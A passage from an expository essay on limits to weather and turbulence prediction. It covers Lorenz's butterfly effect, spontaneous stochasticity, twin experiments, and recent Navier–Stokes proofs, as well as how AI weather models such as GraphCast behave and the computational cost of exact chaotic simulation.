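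In the 1963 model, the horizon grows without limit as the initial error shrinks. The 1969 argument instead puts a finite limit on the horizon for every error above zero, so that only an error of exactly zero could allow unlimited prediction. Physicists call this a singular limit. Palmer illustrates it with an example from Michael Berry, in which someone bites into an apple and finds part of a maggot. The smaller the part, the more of the maggot the person has eaten, but finding none may mean the apple never had one.

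Some meteorologists reject the new label. In *Three Kinds of Butterfly Effects within Lorenz Models*, Shen, Pielke and colleagues treat sensitive dependence as the accepted meaning of "butterfly effect" and call the role of small-scale processes in limiting prediction "hypothetical". That is too cautious about the upward spread of errors, which statistical calculations and direct simulations of turbulent flows have both confirmed well, according to Eyink and Goldenfeld (2025) in *Beyond chaos*. It is harder to show that the horizon stops growing as the initial error shrinks, because this requires simulating an enormous range of scales.

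### Starting from the motion of molecules

Bandak and colleagues asked how long a forecast would stay accurate if the forecaster knew every eddy perfectly and the only error came from thermal noise, the random motion of molecules. In the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, this noise has a strength of about 2.6 × 10⁻³⁹ relative to the large-scale flow, so modellers normally leave it out.

Nobody can simulate this air in full. Its Reynolds number, which measures how weak viscosity is compared with the fluid's inertia, is about 228 million, while Bandak and colleagues put the limit of the best simulations at about 500. They instead used a shell model, which represents the motion at each size with one complex number and doesn't record where in the flow the motion occurs. Each size is half the one before. Each number changes in response to those for nearby sizes, and viscosity acts mainly at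 small sizes.

They started many runs from exactly the same state, with different random noise in each. The smallest scales became unpredictable first, followed by larger and larger ones. For every size above about 10 cm, the variance between the runs (their average squared distance from the mean) reached half its final level after 3.4 turnovers of an eddy of that size. By this measure, thermal noise makes the motion of 10 cm eddies largely unpredictable in about two seconds and that of 1 km eddies in about 17 minutes, close to the 13 minutes that the simple sum gives.

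Above 10 cm, the strength of the noise made no difference to these times. Bandak and colleagues estimate that the flow would become predictable again only if the noise were weaker than about e^(−√Re), where Re is the Reynolds number. For this air, that is roughly 10⁻⁶⁵⁰⁰. Two different kinds of noise also led to the same spread of outcomes, so forecasters could predict the probabilities but not the outcome of any single run.

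The shell model is a large simplification, since its eddies have no shape or position. The researchers also deliberately chose starting states with motion at every scale, because from a smooth start they would have had to wait for small-scale motion to develop. The results are therefore good evidence about air that is already turbulent, but weaker evidence about calm air.

### Randomness from deterministic equations

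Physicists call this behaviour spontaneous stochasticity. A fluid's motion stays random as its viscosity and noise both shrink towards zero, even though the equations that remain at zero, the Euler equations for a fluid with no viscosity, contain nothing random.

A simpler equation shows how this can happen. Take two specks of dust in turbulent air, and suppose the gap *x* between them widens at a rate equal to its own cube root, in line with Kolmogorov's theory:

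d*x*/d*t* = *x*^(1/3)

Under the cube-root equation, a gap of 0.001 grows to 1 in 1.485 units of time. A gap of a millionth takes 1.49985 units, and no gap, however small, takes longer than 1.5. If the gap *x* instead grew exponentially, at a rate equal to *x*, the same two gaps would take 6.9 and 13.8 units. When the gap is zero, the cube-root equation has more than one solution. The specks can stay together forever, or they can start to separate at any moment and be 1 apart 1.5 units later. The equation doesn't determine which of these happens, even though it has no random term.

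Eyink and Goldenfeld regard this lack of a unique solution as the one crucial element Lorenz missed. Mathematicians have proved that the Euler equations also have many solutions from some rough starting states. Spontaneous stochasticity requires this non-uniqueness, but non-uniqueness alone doesn't explain why noise should always produce the same probabilities.

Mathematicians have proved the whole effect in a few toy models. Mailybaev and Moriconi describe one with infinitely many levels, each holding a pair of numbers. Level 0 updates once per unit of time, level 1 twice, level 2 four times, and so on. At each update, level n adds the pair from level n + 1 to its own and applies a chaotic stretching and folding rule. The starting values determine level 0 at time 1. But level 0 at time 2 depends on level 1 at time 1, which depends on level 2 at time ½, which depends on level 3 at time ¼,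 and this chain never reaches time 0. So every starting state has infinitely many possible futures. If the modeller cuts off the levels at some depth, adds noise there and then moves the cut-off deeper, the probability distribution of outcomes converges to a single limit, which is the same for a wide range of noise.

Mailybaev and Moriconi call spontaneous stochasticity a research programme rather than a settled fact for the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations. Recent simulations have supported it. Eyink and Goldenfeld describe a study by Ortiz and colleagues that added thermal noise to a version of the fluid equations restricted to a sparse set of wavenumbers. The results were consistent with spontaneous stochasticity whether the flow started rough or smooth. If it starts smooth, however, randomness can survive in the limit only after the flow has developed a singularity, a point at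 which it stops being smooth.

In *Computing statistical Euler limits of the Navier–Stokes equations in three dimensions*, Grafen, Rohner and Simonis (2026) computed probability distributions of three-dimensional flows as viscosity fell towards zero. The distributions approached a limit that did not seem to depend on how the simulation damped its smallest scales. We would expect this if the flows were spontaneously stochastic, but it could also happen if they were not.

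Evidence from laboratories is still inconclusive. Experimenters would have to track many particles that start very close together, and follow them for much of a large eddy's turnover time. Tuteri and Freitas (2026), in *Designing turbulence through hierarchies*, suggest building a simpler system, a chain of rigid pendulums in which each link has half the length and mass of the one before. They simulated the chain from 64 starting states, running each 128 times with different thermal noise. Uncertainty spread from the small links to the large ones in about 0.3 of the period of the largest motion. They simulated only one very low viscosity, and have yet to check whether the result holds as viscosity falls further and the chain gets longer. An electrical circuit could follow the same equations and may be easier to build than a chain with very small links.

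### Whether a butterfly's disturbance survives

Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) argue in *Butterfly effects*, a letter responding to Palmer's article, that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas. They say friction between molecules dominates at the tiny scale on which a butterfly disturbs the air, so the disturbance turns into heat before it can organise anything larger. They still accept that prediction has limits, according to a summary of the letter on Shen's website.

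In his reply in *Butterfly effects*, Palmer (2024) called their model plausible but heuristic, and said that no one has rigorously proved or disproved the real butterfly effect. He cited work by Bandak and colleagues suggesting that large circulations may be sensitive even to the motion of individual molecules.

Palmer has the stronger argument about prediction. A wingbeat's energy soon turns into heat, but the wingbeat can still make a forecast for Texas fail by slightly changing how nearby eddies move. Those eddies have their own energy and can amplify the difference. Wingbeats are also centimetres across, many times larger than the half-millimetre eddies at which viscosity takes over in the turbulent air that Bandak and colleagues describe. In still air, with no eddies to amplify it, the disturbance could well die out. If thermal noise is enough to limit prediction, the limit would exist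 even without butterflies.

### What mathematicians have proved

While a flow stays smooth, the Navier–Stokes equations allow it only one future, and that future depends continuously on its starting state, so a forecaster could predict it accurately up to any chosen time if the initial error were small enough. Lorenz's claim can be exactly true of these equations only if a flow starts out rough or later stops being smooth. When Palmer's article appeared in May 2024, nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth could stop being smooth.

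Mathematicians now know that a smooth fluid flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof, found by the company's AI agents, for a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force. The fluid forms a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite. Two months later, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that a breakdown can also happen with no outside force, as Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

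For some flows, even perfect data and unlimited computing would not give a smooth solution beyond a certain time. A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, and OpenAI notes that a modeller would have to follow individual particles at that point. These proofs do not show that errors in ordinary turbulence spread from small eddies to large ones in a fixed time.

A breakdown can also depend on very small outside influences. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) proved in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* that any smooth flow has another close to it that starts with the same velocity but breaks down because a slightly different force acts on it. The added force can be very strong and still count as slight, as long as it is brief and acts in a tiny region.

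Proofs of non-uniqueness come closer to what Lorenz claimed. *Nonuniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes Equation* (2025) gave a computer-assisted proof that a single starting state can have infinitely many futures that all satisfy the equations in a generalised sense and obey a limit on energy. *A Viscous Cascade Construction of Nonunique Leray–Hopf Solutions* (Hou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved a similar result without computer assistance. The futures in this proof all begin from exactly the same state and are smooth at every later moment.

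In one proved example, a fluid has more than one possible future from the same starting state, and better measurement cannot extend the forecast horizon. Suppose two of these futures clearly differ after one second. The energy of the difference between them is as small as we like if we look early enough, yet the difference at one second stays the same. Any nonzero measurement error, however small in energy, could therefore prevent us from telling which future to forecast. But the example needs a very unusual starting state, in which the fluid's speed grows without limit towards a single point, and nobody has proved that ordinary turbulence behaves in the same way.

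## How far ahead the weather can be predicted

Most meteorologists think nobody can forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. This limit applies to large weather systems, and usually to one quantity, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. Maps of this height show the large highs and lows that steer storms. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) gives much shorter limits for other quantities. Rainfall from thunderstorms and other small systems is predictable for one to two days, and the strength of a tropical cyclone for one to three days after it peaks.

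### Where the two-week figure came from

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's 1969 argument about eddies. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, members of a US National Academy of Sciences panel that was considering whether to observe the whole atmosphere at once. The panel measured how fast small errors grew in several early computer models of the atmosphere, chiefly one from the University of California, Los Angeles. It reported that errors doubled in five days and put the limit at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer".

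An error that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in two weeks, so the two-week limit holds for a forecast that starts with about a seventh of the saturated error. Halving the starting error would have added five days, and halving it again another five, so the panel's figure was closer to a practical limit than an intrinsic one. Some of the panel's own simulations stayed predictable for longer, between 19 and 29 days depending on the shape of the initial error.

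Lorenz explained why better measurement might not extend the limit, and in his 1969 model the limit for the largest scales was also about two weeks. That is probably why later writers credited him with the two-week figure as well as the explanation. His own estimate was "perhaps three weeks", and he warned that it rested on assumptions he could not rigorously defend. He also tried the test he had proposed in 1963, searching weather records for pairs of nearly identical states. The records were too short to contain close matches, so he extrapolated from poor ones and estimated that small errors double in less than three days.

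*Exploring the Origin* compares the two-week limit to Moore's law, describing it as a reasonable extrapolation from the models of the 1960s and not as fundamental physics. That is a fair description of the 1966 figure, which was based mainly on an estimate of how quickly forecast errors double that turned out to be wrong. Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, notes that estimates of the doubling time fell from about five days to between 1.2 and 1.7 days as models became more realistic. With a doubling time of 1.5 days and the starting error implied by the 1966 figure, forecasts would fail after about four days. They last longer because forecasters now start with much smaller errors. The case for a limit near two weeks therefore depends on newer experiments.

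### Twin experiments

In a twin experiment, which Lorenz suggested in 1963, researchers run two nearly identical simulations, treat one as the real weather and measure how long the other resembles it. The result estimates the intrinsic limit of prediction if errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere.

Judt used a global model with a grid spacing of 4 km, fine enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly. The control run covered 20 days in October and November 2012. Judt then repeated it with random temperature changes of about 0.01°C, far smaller than any real observing error. Within 12 hours the differences between the runs had grown rapidly in thunderstorm areas and along weather fronts, and by day 5 they had spread through the whole lower atmosphere. They reached saturation on day 17. Only one pair of runs lasted long enough to show this, so Judt prefers to put the limit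 at "around 2–3 weeks".

At first the error doubled in less than an hour, so halving the initial error would have extended the forecast by less than an hour. Between days 3 and 10 it doubled about every 1.6 days. This change fits the theory of turbulence, in which a −5/3 spectrum gives a finite horizon and a −3 spectrum does not. The atmosphere has both, with a slope near −3 for large weather systems and near −5/3 for features smaller than about 400 km. For the first two days, the errors in Judt's study grew as the theory predicts for a −5/3 spectrum, and after that as it predicts for a −3 spectrum. After the early burst, however, they grew at many sizes at once, so the picture of errors spreading step by step from smaller eddies to larger ones is too simple for the real atmosphere.

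In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested how much forecasts would gain from more accurate starting states. They ran the 9 km model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ten times from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. When the starting differences between runs matched the real uncertainty in ECMWF's data, the differences reached saturation after 10 to 12 days. When the starting differences were ten times smaller, saturation took 14 to 15 days.

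The growth of error in these runs closely followed an equation that Lorenz had proposed in 1982 and others later modified:

d*ε*/d*t* = (*αε* + *β*)(1 − *ε*)

Here *ε* is the energy of the error as a fraction of its saturated level, and the factor (1 − *ε*) stops the growth at saturation. The rate *α* describes error growth in large weather systems, which is proportional to the existing error. The rate *β* describes the error that small-scale processes such as thunderstorms keep adding, however small the large-scale error is. A forecaster can extend the horizon indefinitely by shrinking the initial error only if *β* is zero, because otherwise even a forecast that starts with no error soon acquires one.

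The table shows the time until *ε* reaches 80%, with *α* at 0.5 per day. These values are illustrative, chosen to give horizons close to those in the experiment. Energy depends on the square of the error, so each step from 1% to 0.01% to 0.0001% makes the initial error ten times smaller.

| Initial error energy, as a share of saturation | Horizon if *β* = 0.001 per day | Horizon if *β* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
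| 1% | 11.6 days | 12.0 days |
| 0.01% | 15.1 days | 21.2 days |
| 0.0001% | 15.2 days | 30.4 days |
| None | 15.2 days | No limit |

With *β* above zero, the first tenfold cut in initial error adds three and a half days to the horizon, and all later tenfold cuts together add about two hours. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that further cuts after the first tenfold one might add only hours or minutes. But they estimate that cutting today's initial error by 20% would still add about one day, and halving it about two. The horizon is also shorter for smaller weather features. Even with the smaller starting differences, the runs lost all predictability within 3 days for features under 200 km across, within 5 days for those under 400 km and within 10 days for those under 1,000 km.

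Other models give similar results. Zhang and colleagues ran one pair of ten-day forecasts with an American 3 km model, and the errors grew at much the same rate. Selz, Riemer and Craig, in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, tested 12 dates spread over a year with a German model and found a potential gain of four to five days. The limit varies by region. *Atmospheric predictability of the tropics, middle latitudes, and polar regions*, which reanalyses Judt's simulations, found that the tropics stay predictable for longer.

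Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the methods that Zhang and colleagues used. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) restates the gain as five days "at best", given a nearly perfect model. That condition is the main weakness of every twin experiment. The models give similar limits, but those limits would all be too short if every model overestimated how strongly thunderstorms disturb large weather systems.

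### How good forecasts are in 2026

Forecasters often measure skill by the anomaly correlation, which compares the predicted and observed departures from the seasonal average. It is 1 when the two patterns match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated, and forecasters usually treat 0.6 as the lowest useful value. Zhang and colleagues reported that ECMWF's forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height stayed above 0.6 for up to about 10 days, compared with 7 days thirty years earlier, a gain of one day per decade. Forecasts of hurricane tracks improved even faster. In the Atlantic, the average five-day error in 2016 was smaller than the average two-day error in 1990.

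If the intrinsic limit for midlatitude weather is 15 days, forecasts that improve by one day per decade would reach it in the late 2060s. AI has already brought faster progress than that. ECMWF now runs two forecasting systems, the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) and the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which began issuing operational forecasts in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI system's errors are 5 to 15% lower for most variables out to 15 days. For rain and snow, this gives up to one extra day of lead time.

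Haiden (2026), in a presentation of ECMWF's test results, reports that the physics-based system's forecasts of air temperature near the ground have improved by about 1% a year, and that the AI system adds another 10 to 15%. An improvement of that size would have taken a decade or more at the old rate. The AI system predicts the paths of tropical cyclones more accurately than the physics-based system but tends to underestimate their strength. ECMWF announced upgrades to both systems in 2026, and the new version of the AI system also forecasts waves and snow cover. At longer lead times, forecasters predict weekly averages instead of the weather on a given day. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes the experimental AI forecasts that ECMWF has begun making at this range, up to six weeks ahead.

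These gains have moved the practical limit, but they are not evidence about the intrinsic one.

### How an AI model steps forward

A physics-based model calculates how air moves by solving equations over many short time steps. The ECMWF model that Zhang and colleagues used advanced 450 seconds at a time, so a ten-day forecast took 1,920 steps. An AI weather model instead uses decades of past weather to learn what tends to follow a given state, and it takes far longer steps.

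GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, takes two descriptions of the global atmosphere, one for the present and one for six hours earlier. Each gives quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity at points on a grid, at 13 levels above the ground. GraphCast uses these to calculate the state six hours ahead, then uses that result and the present state as the input for the next step. After 40 steps, it has a ten-day forecast. This chain of steps is called a rollout. ECMWF's AI system also moves forward six hours at a time.

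Errors in each output become errors in the next input, so developers have tried to use fewer steps. Huawei's Pangu-Weather has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and users can cover most of a long forecast with the 24-hour one. Kieu trained a separate model for each lead time up to ten days, so that each forecast needed only one step. These models were more accurate than a model that took repeated one-hour steps. But Kieu used a small network and a very coarse grid, with points 5 degrees apart, so the result may not hold for the best models. Chaos still limits a single-step forecast, because a network has little to learn once the starting state no longer constrains the outcome.

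All these models need a starting state. ECMWF produces one, called an analysis, by combining observations from satellites, aircraft and weather stations with a recent short-range forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system that makes forecasts directly from observations. Most AI models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by producing the same kind of analysis from old observations.

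### Whether AI models show the butterfly effect

AI models run faster and take less computing than physics-based models, so researchers could use them for far more twin experiments. That would help only if tiny errors grow in them as they do in the atmosphere. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested six models: Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora, FourCastNet, NeuralGCM and GenCast. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that calculates large-scale air movements from physics and uses AI for smaller processes.

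They started each model from five versions of the weather on 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America. The versions differed by 0.1% of the uncertainty in ECMWF's data. For comparison, they ran a physics-based model, ICON, on grids from 2.5 to 80 km. They looked for six signs that earlier research had linked to the butterfly effect, by which they mean Lorenz's stronger claim that prediction has a finite limit.

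The first three signs are that tiny differences should grow much faster than ordinary forecast errors, that they should do so where rain is falling, and that their pattern on the map should differ from that of ordinary errors. The fourth is that growth starts at the smallest scales. The fifth is that the error grows mainly through divergent wind, which is air that spreads outwards, for example from the tops of storm clouds, instead of rotating around highs and lows. The last is that the horizon stops lengthening even as the initial differences keep shrinking.

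The AI models fell into two groups, but FourCastNet and NeuralGCM changed groups depending on the type of computer chip. On ordinary processors, they behaved like Pangu-Weather and Aurora. On graphics processors, which their developers intended them to run on, they behaved more like GraphCast and GenCast, which produced numerical noise.

| Sign | ICON (physics-based) | AI models without noise | AI models with noise |
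|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast early growth | Yes | No | To varying degrees |
| Growth where rain falls | Yes | No | No |
| Pattern unlike ordinary errors | Yes | No | Varies |
| Growth starts at small scales | Yes | No | Partly, from noise |
| Growth mainly through divergent wind | Yes | No | No |
| Finite horizon | Yes, 12–13 days | No | Weak to clear signs |

In the finest ICON run, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. In the AI models without noise, tiny differences grew no faster than large ones, or even shrank at first. These models therefore imply that forecasters could extend the horizon indefinitely by measuring the atmosphere more precisely.

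GraphCast seemed to do better, with fast early growth and a horizon of about 15 days. But its differences were spread fairly evenly over the map and were unrelated to rain. Selz and Craig attribute them to rounding and other numerical errors, which were larger than the differences they had introduced. On an ordinary processor, this noise was much weaker and the horizon rose to about 17 days, so GraphCast's limit depends on the chip and is not a property of the atmosphere.

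Selz and Craig used only one starting date and compared the AI models with another model rather than with real weather. Running ICON at 2.5 km for the final test would have taken too much computing, so the horizon of 12 to 13 days comes from coarser versions. It is shorter than Judt's 17 days partly because they counted a forecast as failed when its error reached 25% of saturation. Still, ICON showed all six signs at every resolution where they tested for them, while no AI model showed a physically consistent set.

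As far as anyone knows, this failure doesn't make everyday AI forecasts worse. Real starting errors are about a thousand times larger than the ones in this test, and after two days errors grew at similar rates in all the models. In ICON, faster growth appeared only when the initial error fell below about a tenth of today's level. AI models miss this faster growth, probably because their training data contain errors much larger than the differences in the test. An AI model can therefore forecast very well but be unreliable for estimating the intrinsic limit.

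### Starting states chosen with hindsight

The strongest recent challenge to the two-week limit comes from the AI model GraphCast. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) searched for the starting states from which GraphCast would have predicted the weather of 2020 most accurately, using 732 start times, two a day.

For each start time, Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from the ERA5 state and compared the forecast with what happened next. They then calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the total error, and adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce it. Developers use the same method to train neural networks, but they adjust the network instead of the input. Vonich and Hakim began by fitting the first two days, repeated the adjustment up to 100 times, and then lengthened the period by three days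 at a time until it reached 14 days.

The average squared error at ten days fell by 86%, which means the typical error fell by about 63%. The squared error fell by at least 77% in every case. Vonich and Hakim then fitted a subset of 61 cases over 32 days. In these cases, forecasts of 500-hectopascal height kept an anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 27.5 days and had statistically significant skill for 33 days. The changes to the starting states were no larger than the typical error in an analysis.

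Vonich and Hakim argued that if the two-week limit were real, no starting state should give a skilful forecast beyond it. They suggested that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems.

However, fitting a chaotic model to a known outcome is easier than predicting that outcome. In the doubling map, for example, each step brings the next binary digit of the starting number to the front. Someone could toss a coin 100 times and use the results as the digits of a starting number, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The map would then reproduce all 100 tosses, giving a value of at least one half for each head and a smaller value for each tail, but this would not show that coin tosses are predictable.

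Adjusting GraphCast's starting state gives much less freedom than this to fit the weather. Over 32 days, the starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather the forecast has to match, and even ten times as many rounds of adjustment barely reduced the error further. But neighbouring numbers in a weather map are closely related, so matching them is easier than that percentage suggests.

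Performance after the fitted period is a better test. In the cases fitted over 14 days, the error began to grow faster after day 14 and caught up with that of the ordinary forecasts near day 30. A forecast that closely matches the weather on day 14 is much like a new forecast started that day from a good analysis, and these forecasts kept their advantage for about another 16 days. In the cases fitted over 32 days, significant skill ended on day 33. Both results are compatible with a limit of about two weeks for weather that the forecaster has not already seen.

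The required precision is another obstacle. Vonich and Hakim stopped at 14 days in most cases because longer periods needed adjustments too fine for 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. For the 32-day cases they switched to 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16. They also ran a twin experiment with GraphCast and found that small errors doubled about once a day. At that rate, a 30-day forecast would require an initial error about a billion times smaller than the saturated error. So even if the atmosphere has no finite limit, as the GraphCast results imply, no foreseeable instruments could measure its starting state precisely enough.

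### Better starting states or compensation for a faulty model

The adjusted starting states might be closer to the true weather, or they might contain errors that happen to cancel GraphCast's own. Researchers can test this by running a different model from the same states. If its forecasts also improve, the states are probably closer to the true weather.

Vonich and Hakim gave all 732 adjusted states to Pangu-Weather. On average, its squared error fell most on day 4, by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather uses only one of the two starting times, lacks some of GraphCast's variables and has a finer grid. But an earlier study by Vonich and Hakim of a single heatwave had found similar gains in both models, and the larger sample did not reproduce that result.

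Some of the correction was probably real. On average, the adjustments strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. Vonich and Hakim repeated the fitting for 12 cases with a different reconstruction of past weather and got similar results, so the gains do not depend on ERA5 alone.

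In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 start dates in 2017. Over ten days, adjusting only the starting state cut the squared error by 79%, adjusting only the model cut it by 76%, and adjusting both cut it by 80%. A large improvement therefore can't show whether the original error came from the starting state or the model.

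Fitting just 1,536 parameters, about 0.004% of GraphCast's total, cut the squared error on day 10 by 71%. They had to reproduce only one ten-day stretch of weather, so the lower error isn't evidence that the model improved in general. The result makes the gains from adjusting the starting state less impressive, because it shows how easily someone who knows the outcome can steer GraphCast towards it.

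Vonich and Hakim then used Pangu-Weather to check changes to the starting state. They accepted a change only if it improved the forecasts of both Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, and otherwise allowed changes only to GraphCast itself. The table shows how much the adjusted starting states alone reduced the typical error in 500-hectopascal height over ten days.

| Model | Without the referee | With the referee |
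|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather | 14% | 21% |

The gap between the models narrowed from 64 percentage points to 10, which suggests that much of GraphCast's original gain came from compensating for the model's own errors. The remaining gains of 21% and 31% are more likely to reflect real corrections to the analysis, but they don't prove it. Pangu-Weather no longer provided an independent test, because Vonich and Hakim had selected changes that improved its forecasts of weather they already knew. Both models were also trained on ERA5 and may share its errors. A third model, or observations that ERA5 did not use, would provide a stronger test.

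Vonich and Hakim now say that overfitting casts doubt on their earlier view that the 30-day results were evidence for a longer intrinsic limit, and they seem to be right. GraphCast cannot show whether errors in thunderstorms limit the prediction of larger systems, because the version Vonich and Hakim used has grid points one degree apart, about 110 km at the equator, and does not represent individual thunderstorms. The twin experiments with fine-grid physics models remain the better evidence, and they indicate a limit of roughly two to three weeks for midlatitude weather.

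The hindcasts could still lead to better forecasts if some of the corrections are predictable. But most of each correction was specific to its date, and its resemblance to later corrections faded within a day or two. The simplest correction a forecaster could apply in advance is the average of all 732. When Vonich and Hakim added it to every starting state, the squared error over 30 days fell by only 1 to 2%.

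## What exact simulation costs

Suppose a forecaster knows a system's exact rules and starting state, so that only computing power limits the forecast. Often the precision of the measurements or the number of possible futures grows exponentially with lead time, multiplying by the same factor each extra day, while the computation for a single forecast grows much more slowly. Whether the computation also grows exponentially, as is commonly claimed, depends on the system and on what the forecaster wants to know.

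### A small chaotic system

Computers round numbers, usually to about 16 significant digits, and in a chaotic system a rounding error grows just as a measurement error does. When researchers solved Lorenz's three equations from 1963 with 29 standard methods, the solutions agreed for about the first 35 of the equations' time units and then differed depending on the method.

In *On the reliability of computed chaotic solutions of nonlinear differential equations*, Shijun Liao (2009) got much further by storing more digits. The method moves forward in steps of 0.01 units. At each step it adds up a Taylor series, whose terms use the present rate of change, the rate at which that rate is changing, and so on. Keeping more terms makes each step more accurate. Liao found that each extra digit extended the reliable solution by about 2.5 units and each extra term by about 3, however long the solution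 already was.

Liao and Wang (2013), in *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaotic solutions of Lorenz equation*, computed a reliable solution over 10,000 time units. Over that time a tiny error grows by a factor of about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰, so they stored every number to 4,180 digits and kept 3,500 terms of the Taylor series. The run took 221 hours on 1,200 processors of a Chinese supercomputer, and a second run with 4,515 digits and 3,600 terms confirmed the result. Qin and Liao (2023), in *A Self-Adaptive Algorithm of the Clean Numerical Simulation (CNS) for Chaos*, needed only 37 hours for the same simulation on 1,200 processors of another supercomputer. Part of the reduction in time came from using fewer digits as the run progressed, since the accumulated error late in the run is far larger than the last digits.

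The number of digits grows in proportion to the lead time, but the computation grows faster, because longer numbers take longer to multiply and extra terms require more multiplications. Together with the number of steps, these effects make the work in Liao's method grow roughly as the fourth or fifth power of the lead time. Doubling the lead time therefore multiplies the work by 16 to 32, however long the forecast already is. If the work grew exponentially, each doubling would multiply it by a much larger factor than the last.

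A poor choice of method can still make computing time grow exponentially with the length of the simulation. Liao and Wang cite an estimate that the common fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which can gain accuracy only by taking smaller steps, would need 3.1 × 10¹⁶⁰ years to simulate just 1,000 time units.

In *On the complexity of solving initial value problems*, Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2012) proved a theorem that covers Lorenz's equations and every other system whose rates of change are polynomials, such as *XY* − (8/3)*Z*. A computer can find the state of such a system at time *T* with work that grows only as a power of *T*, of the number of digits wanted and of the largest value that any variable reaches. Lorenz's variables stay within bounds, but in other polynomial systems a variable can become infinite in a finite time. *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary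 Differential Equations* (2016) notes that no algorithm can always decide whether a solution lasts until a given time.

Using Liao and Wang's run to forecast a real system would require measuring that system's starting state to about 4,000 digits. Storing one more digit takes very little extra computer memory, but measuring one more digit requires an instrument ten times as precise, so the precision required of the instrument grows exponentially with the number of digits.

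Liao and Wang argue that no starting state in nature is that exact. They calculate that the random motion of molecules makes the average temperature of a 10 km cube of air fluctuate by about one part in 10¹⁹. When they changed one of Lorenz's starting values by 10⁻²⁰ and calculated both solutions accurately, the solutions separated after about 51 time units. This agrees with Liao's rule, which gives 50 units for 20 digits at 2.5 units each. The remaining 9,950 units of the 10,000-unit simulation correctly solve the equations but could not forecast any real fluid.

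### Finer grids

A model of the air or the ocean divides it into boxes. Halving every side of the boxes gives eight times as many, and the time step must usually halve too, so that nothing crosses more than about one box per step. Each halving therefore multiplies the computation by 16, and ten halvings multiply it by about a trillion.

How this cost relates to lead time depends on how much each halving extends the forecast. If every halving added one day, the computation would grow 16-fold per day, which is exponential growth. In turbulence where each halving adds less time than the one before, the cost grows faster still. In Tim Palmer's illustrative weather model, which starts with a horizon of 7 days and can never pass 14, the computation needed for a horizon of *T* days is

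cost = (7 ÷ (14 − *T*))⁴

where 1 is the cost of the original model. A horizon of 10.5 days costs 16 times as much, 12.25 days costs 256 times as much, and 13.9 days costs 24 million times as much.

Simulations are still far from resolving every eddy. *A hybrid MPI-OpenMP scheme for scalable parallel pseudospectral computations for fluid turbulence* (2010) estimates that a complete simulation of flows in the atmosphere or ocean would often need more than 10¹⁸ grid points. *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (2023) describes a turbulence code running on Frontier, an American supercomputer, with 32,768 points along each side of a cube, or about 3.5 × 10¹³ in total. A grid of 10¹⁸ points would be about 30 times finer in each direction, and simulating the same stretch of time would take almost 900,000 times as much computation.

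Models of the whole planet use much coarser grids. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025) presents a model with a grid spacing of 1.25 km, which its developers planned to run for 13 simulated months. Refining the horizontal grid to half a millimetre, the scale of the smallest eddies near the ground, and shortening the time step to match would multiply the computation by more than 10¹⁹, even with the vertical grid unchanged. Modellers therefore represent small eddies with simplified rules.

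### Many particles and many futures

Describing how 50 coins landed on a table takes 50 entries, one for each coin, while listing every way they could have landed takes 2⁵⁰ entries, or about a quadrillion. A forecaster who knows the starting state and has deterministic rules needs only the 50-entry description, because there is only one possible future. Adding coins then increases the computation required, but not exponentially.

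Even a perfectly known quantum state can take a list of numbers that grows exponentially with the size of the system. A qubit is a quantum system with two levels, and a general state of *n* qubits takes 2*ⁿ* numbers, one for each combination of levels. Each added qubit therefore doubles the memory a conventional computer needs, as *Benchmarking Supercomputers with the Jülich Universal Quantum Computer Simulator* (2019) explains. The largest simulation it describes had 48 qubits.

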